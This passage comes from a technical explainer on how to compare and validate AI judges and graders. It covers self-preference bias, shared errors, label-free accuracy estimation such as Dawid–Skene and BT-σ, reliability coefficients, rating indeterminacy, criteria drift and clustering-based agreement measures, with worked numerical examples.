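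Leaving a judge's own company out of the comparison may not be enough. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) reports that judges also favour models trained on data produced by the judge or a model from its family. A reward model trained on one judge's preferences could likewise score higher on a test labelled by that judge. Similarly, Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because some of its labels come from a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude. Testers who have to use AI-made labels can have people relabel a random sample of the items on which the candidate graders disagree, then check whether the same grader still leads.

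### Does a judge prefer its own answers or just judge badly?

Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. For example, if people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, the same model acting as judge would choose it in 68%. A judge can favour its own answers for several reasons.

Judges sometimes prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of strong models' self-preference was justified because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference appeared where the judge's own answer was wrong. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to account for quality and found that some judges still favoured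 their own answers and those of other models from their family.

A judge may also fail to recognise a good answer to a question that it couldn't answer itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this:

1. Find questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong and a rival's was right.
2. Measure how likely the judge is to choose its own wrong answer over the rival's.
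3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measure again.
4. Subtract the second result from the first.

When four earlier studies were repeated with this control, on 37,448 queries, only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 54% of the time, but only 20 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own wrong answer 31% of the time, which was 5 points less often than it chose other models' wrong answers. On MMLU, however, seven of 11 judges still showed significant self-preference.

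Roytburg and colleagues also report that weak judging accounts for 90% of measured self-preference on average. That figure reflects the old measure more than the judges, because a judge choosing at random would have picked its own wrong answers 50% of the time and appeared strongly self-preferring. The 20 points that remain for Qwen are a serious bias.

The control also leaves some favouritism that matters when ranking systems out of its measurement. Models often make the same mistake, so the substitute answer may reach the same wrong conclusion as the judge's own. If the judge accepts both, the control shows no self-preference, even though the judge still rewards systems that make the same mistake it does. Hiding who wrote each answer won't correct this, but checking a sample of verdicts against known answers will reveal it.

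### How much does agreement between judges prove?

In the table of two graders at the start of this section, each is right on 80% of items. They give the same verdict on 808 of the 1,000 items, and 704 (87%) of those shared verdicts are right. If their errors were independent, 94% would be right. A second grader's agreement therefore raises confidence in a verdict from 80% to 87%, a gain of seven points instead of 14. This is why methods that estimate accuracy from agreement alone (covered in the next section) need assumptions about shared errors.

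Confidence doesn't reliably expose shared mistakes. In a small exploratory test of four models on 46 graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six questions that all four got wrong. GPT-4.1 and a Claude model sometimes chose the same wrong option, both with high confidence. With so few shared errors, the overlap could have been due to chance.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI judges with three senior law students. Both groups rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had analysed 22 human rights cases. The judges agreed with one another more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but each judge's correlation with the students' average rating was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but not valid substitutes for people.

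The students' ratings are too noisy to show whether the judges shared a bias or tracked quality fairly well. Nearly all the ratings were near the top of the scale, so the students' alpha was only 0.09 even though they usually came within a point of each other. With an alpha that low, even a judge whose scores matched the true quality of every analysis would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average of three students. We can't tell from the judges' agreement with each other either.

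### Why overlap makes two graders easier to compare

Shared errors do help when both graders face the same items, because they lower d, the share of items on which exactly one grader is right, and with it the number of items that a paired test needs. For two graders with nearly equal error rates e,  this share is about

d = 2e(1 − e)(1 − φ).

When two judges each have an error rate near 20%, the share of items that exactly one of them gets wrong (d) is 32% if their errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0) and 19% if φ is 0.4. Detecting a three-point gap between them with 80% power takes about 2,800 items when φ is 0 and 1,700 when φ is 0.4. Shared errors at this level therefore reduce the number of items needed to find out which judge is better by two fifths, even though they make a second judge nearly redundant on a panel.

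Shared errors do not reduce the number of items needed when they come from wrong labels. If 10% of yes/no labels are wrong at random, φ between the errors of two otherwise independent graders with 20% error rates rises from 0 to 0.17. But the graders disagree as often as before, and the measured accuracy gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.4, so the test needs about 4,400 items instead of 2,800. Before relying on a high φ to reduce the number of labels needed, a tester should have someone recheck a sample of the items that both graders got wrong.

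## Can graders be compared without trusted labels?

Graders can be compared without trusted labels only up to a point. If three graders make independent mistakes, their pairwise agreement rates are enough to work out how accurate each one is. But AI judges seldom make independent mistakes, and a moderate overlap in their mistakes can put the wrong grader first with no sign of the error in the agreement rates. Other statistics that need no labels measure how consistent a grader is, but a grader can make the same mistakes consistently.

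### Three graders and no answer key

The standard method comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true answer. The model gives each observer a table of error rates and assumes that, for any given true answer, observers make mistakes independently.

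The simplest version has yes/no verdicts, equal numbers of good and bad answers, and graders that err equally often on both. Let a be twice a grader's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Let c₁₂ be twice the agreement rate of graders 1 and 2, minus 1. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, and if their mistakes are independent, this works out as

c₁₂ = a₁ × a₂.

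A third grader adds c₁₃ = a₁ × a₃ and c₂₃ = a₂ × a₃. That makes three equations with three unknowns, which Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, solve directly:

a₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃).

For example, three graders might be right on 90%, 80% and 70% of items, with graders 1 and 2 agreeing on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. These three agreement rates alone give c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24. Then a₁ is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%, and the same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two. Graders that were right on 10%, 20% and 30% of items would agree at the same rates, so the user has to assume that the graders are better than chance.

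Leniency can also fool this simple version. Three graders that each pass a random 95% of answers agree with one another 90.5% of the time, and the formula puts all three at 95% accuracy. The covariance of two graders' verdicts removes the agreement that leniency alone produces. If π is the share of good answers and J is Youden's J, then

covariance of graders 1 and 2 = π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂,

which is zero for the random graders. Three graders are still just enough. Their yes/no votes can fall into eight patterns, which gives seven free frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns: a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each grader, and π.

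For more graders or more categories, Dawid and Skene use the EM algorithm, which they call "slow but sure":

1. Guess each item's true category, for example from the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as labels, and calculate each grader's error rates and the share of each category.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each category for every item, so that accurate graders count for more.
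4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Accuracy estimates based on agreement between graders are noisier than estimates based on labels. With 1,000 unlabelled items, grader 1's estimated accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for 1,000 labelled items. About seven unlabelled items give as much precision here as one labelled item, so the method would save money on labelling if its main assumption held.

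### When two of the graders share errors

Suppose graders 2 and 3 are still right on 80% and 70% of items, but are both wrong on 12% of items instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent. They now agree on 74% of items instead of 62%.

| | True accuracy | Estimate, independent errors | Estimate, graders 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Grader 2 | 80% | 80% | 92% |
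| Grader 3 | 70% | 70% | 78% |

The best grader drops to a tie with the worst. The overlap that causes this isn't unusually large. The φ between graders 2 and 3 is 0.33, at the low end of the averages that Kohli measured in real panels. The agreement rates don't reveal the problem, because three equations with three unknowns fit these rates as well as they fit the original ones.

Dividing the formula for a₁ by the one for a₂ shows what went wrong:

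a₁ / a₂ = c₁₃ / c₂₃.

Grader 1 ranks above grader 2 exactly when it agrees more often with grader 3. So the method in effect uses grader 3's verdicts as reference labels, and it favours graders that resemble grader 3, just as AI-made labels favour graders that resemble the AI that made them. But grader 3 can be right only 70% of the time and still rank the other two correctly, provided its mistakes don't overlap more with one grader's mistakes than with the other's. Hurried human ratings of unknown quality may therefore make a better third grader than a strong AI judge related to one of the candidates.

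If all three pairs had a φ of 0.33, the estimates would be about 91%, 89% and 81%. The order would be right, but a ten-point gap between the first two graders would look like a gap of two points.

The distorted estimates also make the model underestimate how often unanimous verdicts are wrong. Its estimate is 0.6%, while the true figure is 2.1% if grader 1's errors remain independent. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid and Skene's model to AI judges, notes that simple vote counts don't reveal these errors either, because a unanimous panel shows no disagreement whether it is right or wrong.

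Disagreement between graders can prove that at least one of them makes errors, even without trusted labels. When two graders give opposite yes/no verdicts, one must be wrong. Graders 1 and 2 disagree on 26% of items, so their error rates add up to at least 26%, and they can't both be more than 87% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this logic to build an alarm. The user sets a minimum grading ability, and a linear program checks whether any possible answer key would let every judge meet it. If none would, at least one judge must fall short, so the alarm never goes off falsely. However, it can't identify which judge falls short, and judges that make the same mistakes don't set it off.

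### What can repair the estimates?

The most dependable fix is to label a small sample. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that overlaps in the graders' errors that the model omits bias label-free accuracy estimates, however many items there are, but don't affect estimates from labelled items. The sample can be small if the graders differ widely in accuracy. If the errors of graders 1 and 2 are independent, a paired test needs about 200 items to detect their ten-point gap with 80% power, and people have to label only the 50 or so on which the two disagree. The three-grader formula therefore saves about 50 labels here, at the risk of ranking the two graders in the wrong order. With a three-point gap and the same rate of disagreement, it would save nearly 600 labels, but a much smaller overlap could then reverse the order.

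With labels, we can also measure more than a judge's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a small human-labelled set to estimate how often a judge accepts correct answers and how often it rejects incorrect ones. We can calculate J from these two rates.

Two recent methods try to get more from each label. *Metric Match* (2026) uses synthetic labels to pick a representative set of items for people to label. In about 84% of comparisons, this gave better estimates of a judge's reliability than labeling random items. It doesn't address how to choose the best of several judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that when combining many judges, using labels to calibrate all of them usually works better than using labels to drop the least accurate.

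Chen and colleagues also describe a way to correct for shared errors without labels. With more than three graders, a tester can estimate each grader's accuracy from every trio that includes it and take the median. If only graders 2 and 3 share errors, adding one independent grader corrects the estimate for grader 1. Correcting the estimate for grader 2 takes six graders in total, because with fewer, at least half of grader 2's trios include grader 3. In a case study on building training data, using the median raised the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 64.8 to 68.1, while the same amount of labelled data gave 71.8. The method relies on most trios having no shared errors, so it suits AI judges poorly, because a typical pair in Kohli's panels did share errors.

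Another option is to model the overlap itself. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for every pair of judges that captures how strongly the two vote together, and let it differ between good and bad items. They combined the votes of six judges on three tasks:

| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
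|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Model with pair terms | 90% | 79% | 68% |

These figures measure the accuracy of the combined verdict, so they show that modelling the overlap helps a panel, but not that it ranks the judges correctly. The model also needs more judges. Votes from three judges give only seven frequencies for estimating 13 unknowns, while votes from six give 63 frequencies for 43 unknowns. Even then, Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest using small labelled sets to decide how much overlap to model.

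### Learning a judge's sharpness from its comparisons

A judge's comparisons contain another clue, because a judge that often guesses will contradict itself. It may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use this in BT-σ, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to several judges:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ((s_i − s_j) / σ_k).

Here σ(x) is the same function as in the original model, s_i and s_j are the qualities of the two answers, and σ_k is a number specific to judge k. When two answers are one point apart, a judge with a σ_k of 0.5 prefers the better one with 88% probability, while a judge with a σ_k of 2 prefers it with only 62%. The fitting procedure estimates the qualities and every σ_k together, using only the judges' probabilities. The value 1/σ_k measures judge k's sharpness. It is meaningful only relative to the other judges'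 values, because doubling all the qualities and every σ_k leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

Qian and colleagues tested eight small open-weight models as judges. On SummEval's summaries, a judge's sharpness correlated at 0.72 with how well its own ranking matched human scores. The correlation was 0.67 on Topical-Chat, a set of dialogue replies. These results are encouraging for a method that uses no labels, but with only eight judges, the 95% confidence interval around 0.72 runs from about 0.04 to 0.95. Llama 3.2 3B was also far worse than the other judges, and one such outlier can account for much of a correlation.

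Sharpness correlated more strongly with self-consistency than with quality. Its correlation with the share of answer trios a judge ranked without contradiction was 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat. This is a problem because a judge can be consistent and wrong. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself, so BT-σ can rate it as sharp and give its preferences extra weight. If most judges share that preference, the final ranking will probably favor longer answers. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without labels nobody can tell a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

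Combining the judges with BT-σ ranked the summaries modestly better than counting all judges equally, with an average correlation with human scores of 0.505 compared with 0.494. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use nearly the same model to rank AI systems. In their simulations, a model that wrongly treated all judges as equally sharp stayed just as biased as the data grew, while its confidence intervals shrank, so the intervals missed the true scores more and more often. A bias shared by most judges would presumably cause the same problem in the judge-aware model, which has no term for shared bias. Xu and colleagues caution that their sharpness parameter describes how clearly a judge follows the ranking the model has learned, not whether the judge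 is correct.

### Item response models

BT-σ resembles the models that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the simplest of these, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct response is σ(θ − b), where θ is the student's ability and b the question's difficulty. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies an extension of this model, the many-facet Rasch model, to AI judges. The extension adds a severity for each rater, which puts strict and lenient judges on a common scale. But it gives every judge the same discrimination, so it can't show which judges are better at separating good answers from bad ones.

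The graded response model lets discrimination vary:

P(score of at least k) = σ(α(θ − β_k)),

where θ is now the quality of an answer, β_k is the threshold for score k, and α is the discrimination. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted it to seven judges. They ran each judge with its original prompt and three slightly altered ones, containing typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Each prompt had its own α and thresholds, while each answer had one θ for all four.

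Since the same judge produced all four sets of scores, θ is the quality of the answer according to that judge. The four prompts act like four graders that share nearly all their errors, so stable results are weak evidence that the judge is right. For example, the judges of generated images had a *marginal reliability* (the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error) between 0.80 and 0.96, but the correlation between their scores and human scores was close to zero.

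Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, found a similar problem by testing judges on answers of known quality. Their model estimates each judge's discrimination and severity, and these estimates passed the usual convergence checks. The researchers then had four open-weight judges score one correct and one wrong answer to each of 1,500 benchmark questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The correct answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32, a gap of only 1.59 points. When the judges could see the benchmark's answer, the gap was 3.30. Guerra and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of items of known quality for testing judges.

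### Why reliability coefficients describe the answers

Choi and colleagues set 0.7 as the lowest acceptable marginal reliability and take a low value to mean that the model is basically unfit to judge. Their own results give reason to doubt this, because GPT-4o's reliability in rating the naturalness of dialogue replies was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that such a figure also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Zhu's main example is KR-20, a coefficient for tests made up of right-or-wrong questions. It is high when the questions tend to rank students the same way. For a judge that marks answers against a checklist of K yes/no points, the formula is

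KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²),

where p_j is the share of answers that get a "yes" on point j, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. The correct verdicts don't appear anywhere in it. A judge that tossed one coin per answer and gave every point on the checklist that result would get a perfect KR-20 of 1.

Zhu tested KR-20 on 210 short science answers, constructed so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist points was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of them and was wrong on 4.7% of the points. KR-20 was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would have scored almost the same as Haiku, so Haiku's score alone is not evidence that it was a mediocre judge.

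The number is low because of the answers. If every answer covers a random half of the checklist, the totals differ only by chance, and even a perfect judge gets a KR-20 near zero. If some answers cover almost everything and others almost nothing, an answer that earns one point tends to earn the others, and KR-20 is high. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with Haiku's error rate got a KR-20 between 0.01 and 0.68, depending on how widely the answers varied. A judge that was wrong 20% of the time on a varied set even scored slightly higher (0.457) than one that was wrong 10% of the time on a more uniform set (0.451).

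Giving two judges the same answers removes this effect, but KR-20 can still be higher for the worse judge. Random errors in Haiku's verdicts would have lowered its KR-20 to about 0.470. Its errors instead tended to fall on the same answers, which made the points look more consistent and brought KR-20 back up to 0.522. The close match with the score from the correct verdicts is therefore partly a coincidence. The usable answers also covered only 13 questions, so the true difference could be 0.07 in either direction.

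Zhu's remedy is to compute every such statistic on the correct labels as well as on the judge's verdicts. The value for the correct labels is what an error-free judge would get on the same answers, so a judge's score means little without it. This check revealed problems with two other borrowed statistics. The dependability index was only 0.54 to 0.68 for the correct labels, depending on the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail verdict matches the one that a much longer checklist would give. With a pass mark of five points, it was higher for Haiku (0.81) than for the correct labels (0.78).

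Without any labels, a team can reword the judge's instructions and measure how much the verdicts change, which tests the judge's consistency but not its accuracy. If some of the answers are labeled, the team can measure the judge's errors directly. For example, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those present, which gives a J of about 0.90. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the labels also showed which lines to rewrite.

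## How can graders be compared when the categories are not fixed in advance?

Zhu's checklist points meant the same thing for every answer, so each verdict was either right or wrong. Many categories are less settled, and how to test two graders fairly depends on what is unsettled. If an item has more than one defensible rating, people should mark every rating they would accept. If people change their criteria while they label, the tester needs to know which version each label follows. If each grader invents its own categories, the tester can ignore the category names and check which items each grader groups together.

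### When an item has several defensible ratings

Some people will call a joking insult between friends toxic, some will call it harmless, and some will find both answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, first circulated as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. More careful raters would not remove the indeterminacy, because nobody has made a mistake.

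Most tests use *forced choice*, in which a rater picks one option even if several seem reasonable. The alternative is a *response set* of every option the rater would accept. Forced choice can rank the wrong judge first if judges resolve ambiguous cases differently from people.

Suppose people rate 100 comments and find 40 clearly toxic, 40 clearly harmless and 20 ambiguous. When they have to choose, they label the ambiguous comments harmless. Judge M sorts the comments into the same three groups, but labels the ambiguous ones toxic when it has to choose. Judge N mislabels ten of the clear comments, five toxic and five harmless, and rates the 20 ambiguous ones clearly harmless.

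| | Judge M | Judge N |
|---|---|---|
| Same forced choice as people | 80% | 90% |
| Same response set as people | 100% | 70% |
| Same decision in a filter that withholds anything people could reasonably call toxic | 100% | 70% |

N leads on forced choice only because it happens to settle the doubtful cases as people do. For the filter, M is much better.

Collecting more forced choices would not solve the problem, because different opinions can lead to the same choices. Suppose 30% of people choose "toxic" and 70% choose "harmless". The share who would accept "toxic" is

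30% + β × 70%,

where β is the probability that someone who chose "harmless" would also have accepted "toxic". If β is 0, the share is 30%, and a filter that acts when at least half of people accept "toxic" lets the comment through. If β is 0.3, the share is 51% and the same filter withholds it. Forced choices alone don't reveal β.

Guerdan and colleagues tested judges on 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. To estimate β for the judges, they had every judge rate all the items ten times each way. β varied widely; for the fluency of summaries, for example, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models.

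The researchers then chose the best judge by each of several agreement measures and tested how well it decided which outputs to withhold and estimated how common a property is. In the published experiments, with nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen by standard forced-choice measures did up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked highest for judging fluency on a forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error. On other tasks, both approaches led to the same judge.

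The 31% is a worst case that depends on an assumed value of β for human raters, because the datasets contained only their forced choices. The researchers tried values across the range they had found for the judges. The best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets until the human β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The experiments don't show how often real raters are above that level.

With response sets, a tester can measure the distance between a judge and people as

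average over items of Σ (h_k − j_k)²,

where h_k is the share of people who would accept option k, and j_k is the share of the judge's runs that accept it. A cheaper solution is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters to use it whenever more than one answer is reasonable. If a team already has a large set of forced choices, it can ask for both kinds of rating on a small sample and estimate β from that. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, 100 such paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets.

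### When the criteria change during labelling

People often find out what they want from an output only after reading several. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this *criteria drift*. In that study, people graded a language model's outputs so that automatic checks could learn from their grades. Although they needed criteria to grade the outputs, they had to grade some to work out what those criteria were. Some people gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with their earlier grades, even though they didn't think it was bad. A labeller's consistency is therefore weak evidence that their criteria have stayed the same.

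Drift in the labeling criteria can hide a large difference between two judges. Suppose a team labels 200 answers, and after the first 100 it decides that an answer without a source should fail. In each half, 20 answers pass under the old rule but fail under the new one. One judge follows the old rule perfectly, and the other follows the new rule perfectly. Each contradicts 20 of the 200 labels, so both score 90%. If the team relabels the first half under the new rule, the first judge scores 80% and the second scores 100%.

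To prevent this, a team can number each version of its criteria, record that number with every label, and score judges only on labels from one version. After a change, it should relabel the earlier items that the change could affect. If the team only wants to compare two yes/no judges, it only needs to relabel the earlier items on which they disagree, which is 20 answers instead of 100 in the example.

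The wording of the criteria can matter more than the choice of judge. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two education experts labelled each of tutors' remarks in mathematics lessons as one of 29 types of teaching move or as none of them. From January to July 2026, they revised their codebook, which defines each type and gives examples, and agreed on labels for 4,032 remarks. Six language models later labelled the same remarks using different versions of the codebook. The accuracies are averages over eight ways of combining the models' verdicts.

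| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Experts' initial version | 53.4% |
| AI revision without expert input | 53.1% |
| Experts' final version, after six months | 57.8% |
| AI revision using experts' answers to questions, best variant | 60.5% |
| AI revision using 120 expert labels with reasons | 64.9% |

The models and the remarks were the same in every row, so changing the codebook alone raised accuracy by up to 11.5 points. A tester who gave two judges different versions of the codebook could easily mistake this gap for a difference in ability. Most of the improvement came from types on which the models had often disagreed. For those types, the F1 score rose from 0.30 with the initial codebook to 0.57 with the best one, while for types on which the models mostly agreed it rose from 0.66 to 0.73.

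The labels in this study also mix several versions of the criteria, because the experts did not update the labels they had agreed on when the codebook changed. A model that followed the final codebook exactly would be marked wrong wherever the experts had since changed their minds. He and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it may have lowered the final codebook's score. It probably doesn't explain the seven-point lead of the best AI revision, because the experts wrote their reasons for that version after they had finished the final codebook. They spent only about three hours each on the 120 labels, but it helped that they had already worked with the material for six months.

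The 120 labels were for remarks on which the models disagreed strongly. He and colleagues measured disagreement with

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n,

where n is the number of models and p_c is the share that choose category c. With six models, D is 0 if all agree, 0.39 if they split three to three, and 1 if each chooses a different category. In a separate test on 825 remarks, accuracy fell as disagreement rose, so a high D is a useful sign of a difficult item or an unclear rule. Models can also agree on the wrong reading of a rule, so experts should check a random sample of the other items too.

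A team can make some of the drift happen earlier, before it pays for most of its labels. In the question-based version, an AI model turned the disagreements into questions about where each category begins and ends. Both experts scored this method 7 out of 7 for raising distinctions they had not considered, but they also found it the most tiring.

### When each grader invents its own categories

A team studying how its AI system fails may ask graders to sort the failures without giving them a list of categories. One grader may create the categories "wrong date" and "wrong name", while another puts both under "factual error". Neither list is the official one, so the team can't compare the graders by counting correct labels.

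Comparing the names with a reference list doesn't work well either. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025), social scientists and language models summarised sentences in a word or short phrase. A group of coders had agreed on a reference phrase for each sentence, but the 100 sentences in the test set had 94 different phrases, so even a good coder would seldom match one exactly. The experts often gave high ratings to human phrases that differed from the reference, and lower ratings to some models' phrases that were closer to it.

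Another approach is to compare whole lists of categories. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) had AI systems invent categories for software engineering material such as issue reports and build logs. One method, TnT-LLM, covered 87% to 90% of the categories that human researchers had defined, depending on the underlying model. This measure allows for differences in wording but doesn't penalise extra categories, and TnT-LLM tended to produce overly complex lists. Covering nearly all the right categories also didn't always make it clear where an item belonged. When several language models independently sorted the material into TnT-LLM's categories, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.57 to 0.65.

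The tester can avoid category names by asking whether each pair of items belongs together. Suppose six failures belong in three groups: {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Grader A merges the first two groups, and grader B splits the first group. Six items make 15 pairs, of which three belong together and 12 do not. H is now the share of matching pairs that a grader keeps together, and F is the share of non-matching pairs that it wrongly joins.

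| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6} | {1}, {2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} |
| H | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| F | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| H − F | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.44 | 0.76 |

H − F, which is Youden's J, gives a tie. The adjusted Rand index, a standard measure of how well two groupings match, puts B well ahead. It is

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E),

where S is the number of pairs that both the grader and the reference put together. If the reference puts t of the N pairs together and the grader puts g together, E = t × g / N is the number expected to match by chance, and M is the average of t and g. For A, t is 3, g is 7 and S is 3, so E is 1.4, M is 5 and the index is 1.6 / 3.6 = 0.44. For B, it is 1.6 / 2.1 = 0.76. The result is the same as Cohen's kappa calculated over the 15 pairs. Both measures are zero for a grader that puts everything in one group or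 every item in a group of its own.

The two measures differ because they weight mistakes differently. H − F falls by 1/3 for each pair wrongly separated but only 1/12 for each pair wrongly joined, so A loses as much for wrongly joining four pairs as B does for wrongly separating one. The adjusted Rand index treats the two kinds of mistake more equally, so A, which made more mistakes, scores lower.

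With more items, the measures can rank the graders in opposite orders. Suppose 100 items belong in ten equal groups, so that 450 pairs belong together and 4,500 do not. A grader that merges two groups wrongly joins 100 pairs, while a grader that splits one group in half wrongly separates 25. H − F is higher for the grader that merges (0.98 versus 0.94), but the adjusted Rand index is higher for the grader that splits (0.97 versus 0.89).

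Which grader is better therefore depends on which mistake does more harm. Splitting one problem into two categories is easier to fix than mixing two problems in one category, because a person can combine categories quickly but has to reread every item to separate them. If the team fixes only the most common problems, however, splitting may be worse, because it can make one common problem look like two rare ones. Reporting H and F separately lets readers judge graders by whichever mistake matters more to them.

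A group of 50 items contains 1,225 pairs and a group of five contains only ten, so a few large groups can decide the result. One misplaced item also affects many pairs, so a bootstrap should resample items instead of pairs. It should also leave out any pair made up of an item and its own copy.

Only the pairs on which the graders disagree need labels here, too. A and B disagree on five of the 15 pairs, and B is right on four of those. People may sort the items differently from one another, so the graders' scores need to be compared with how well people agree with each other, as with any other agreement measure.

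### Asking whether two responses share a source

Sometimes the tester knows which items belong together without asking anyone, as with two summaries of the same article. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use such known pairings to evaluate AI systems without reference answers. They show an AI judge, or critic, two responses and ask whether both come from the same source. H is the share of same-source pairs that the critic recognises, F is the share of different-source pairs that it wrongly calls a match, and the score is again H − F.

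This score indicates how much two systems' responses reveal about each other. The exact quantity is their total-variation mutual information:

I = ½ Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|.

P(x, y) is the probability that the two systems give responses x and y to the same source. P(x)P(y) is the probability that they give those responses to unrelated sources. The sum covers every possible pair of responses. If the two systems' responses are independent, I is zero.

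A critic's H − F can't be higher than I. Each pair of responses the critic calls a match adds P(x, y) to H and P(x)P(y) to F, so it changes H − F by P(x, y) − P(x)P(y). H − F is therefore highest when the critic says "match" for exactly the pairs where this difference is positive. The differences across all pairs add up to zero, so the positive ones add up to half the sum of all the absolute differences, which is I. Robertson (2025) notes in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* that the best possible critic reaches I, and any other critic's H − F is a lower bound on I.

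For example, suppose two systems each summarise a company report as "up" or "down". When they summarise the same report, both output "up" 40% of the time, both output "down" 40% of the time, and each of the two mixed combinations occurs 10% of the time. When they summarise unrelated reports, each of the four combinations occurs 25% of the time. Each probability therefore differs by 0.15 between the two cases, and I is ½ × 4 × 0.15 = 0.30. A critic that outputs "match" whenever the words agree has an H of 0.8 and an F of 0.5, so its H − F is 0.30, equal to I. A critic that outputs "match" only when both words are "up" has an H − F of 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.

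When two critics judge the same responses, H − F has the same limit for both, so the critic with the higher H − F discriminates better on this question. A low score from a single critic could mean either that the critic is weak or that the responses have little in common. In a small sample, chance can raise the measured H − F above I.

The measure is closely related to Cohen's kappa. If two graders label the same items, a simple critic can say "match" whenever their labels are identical. Its H is then their observed agreement p_o, and its F is their chance agreement p_e, so

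κ × (1 − p_e) = p_o − p_e ≤ I.

Robertson and Koyejo describe mutual information as a lower bound on a normalised kappa, but in general it is an upper bound. If one of two graders swaps the names "good" and "bad", kappa can fall as low as −1 while mutual information stays the same. Because mutual information doesn't depend on what the categories are called, it also suits graders that have invented their own names.

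### How well does the same-source question detect bad responses?

Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on two translation datasets, seven summarisation datasets and one peer-review dataset. For each dataset, they prompted a model to act as 29 or 30 different systems. Some were faithful to the source, some changed only the style, and others distorted the content or made little effort. They used GPT-4o mini as the critic and checked whether two faithful responses scored higher than a faithful response paired with a problematic one.

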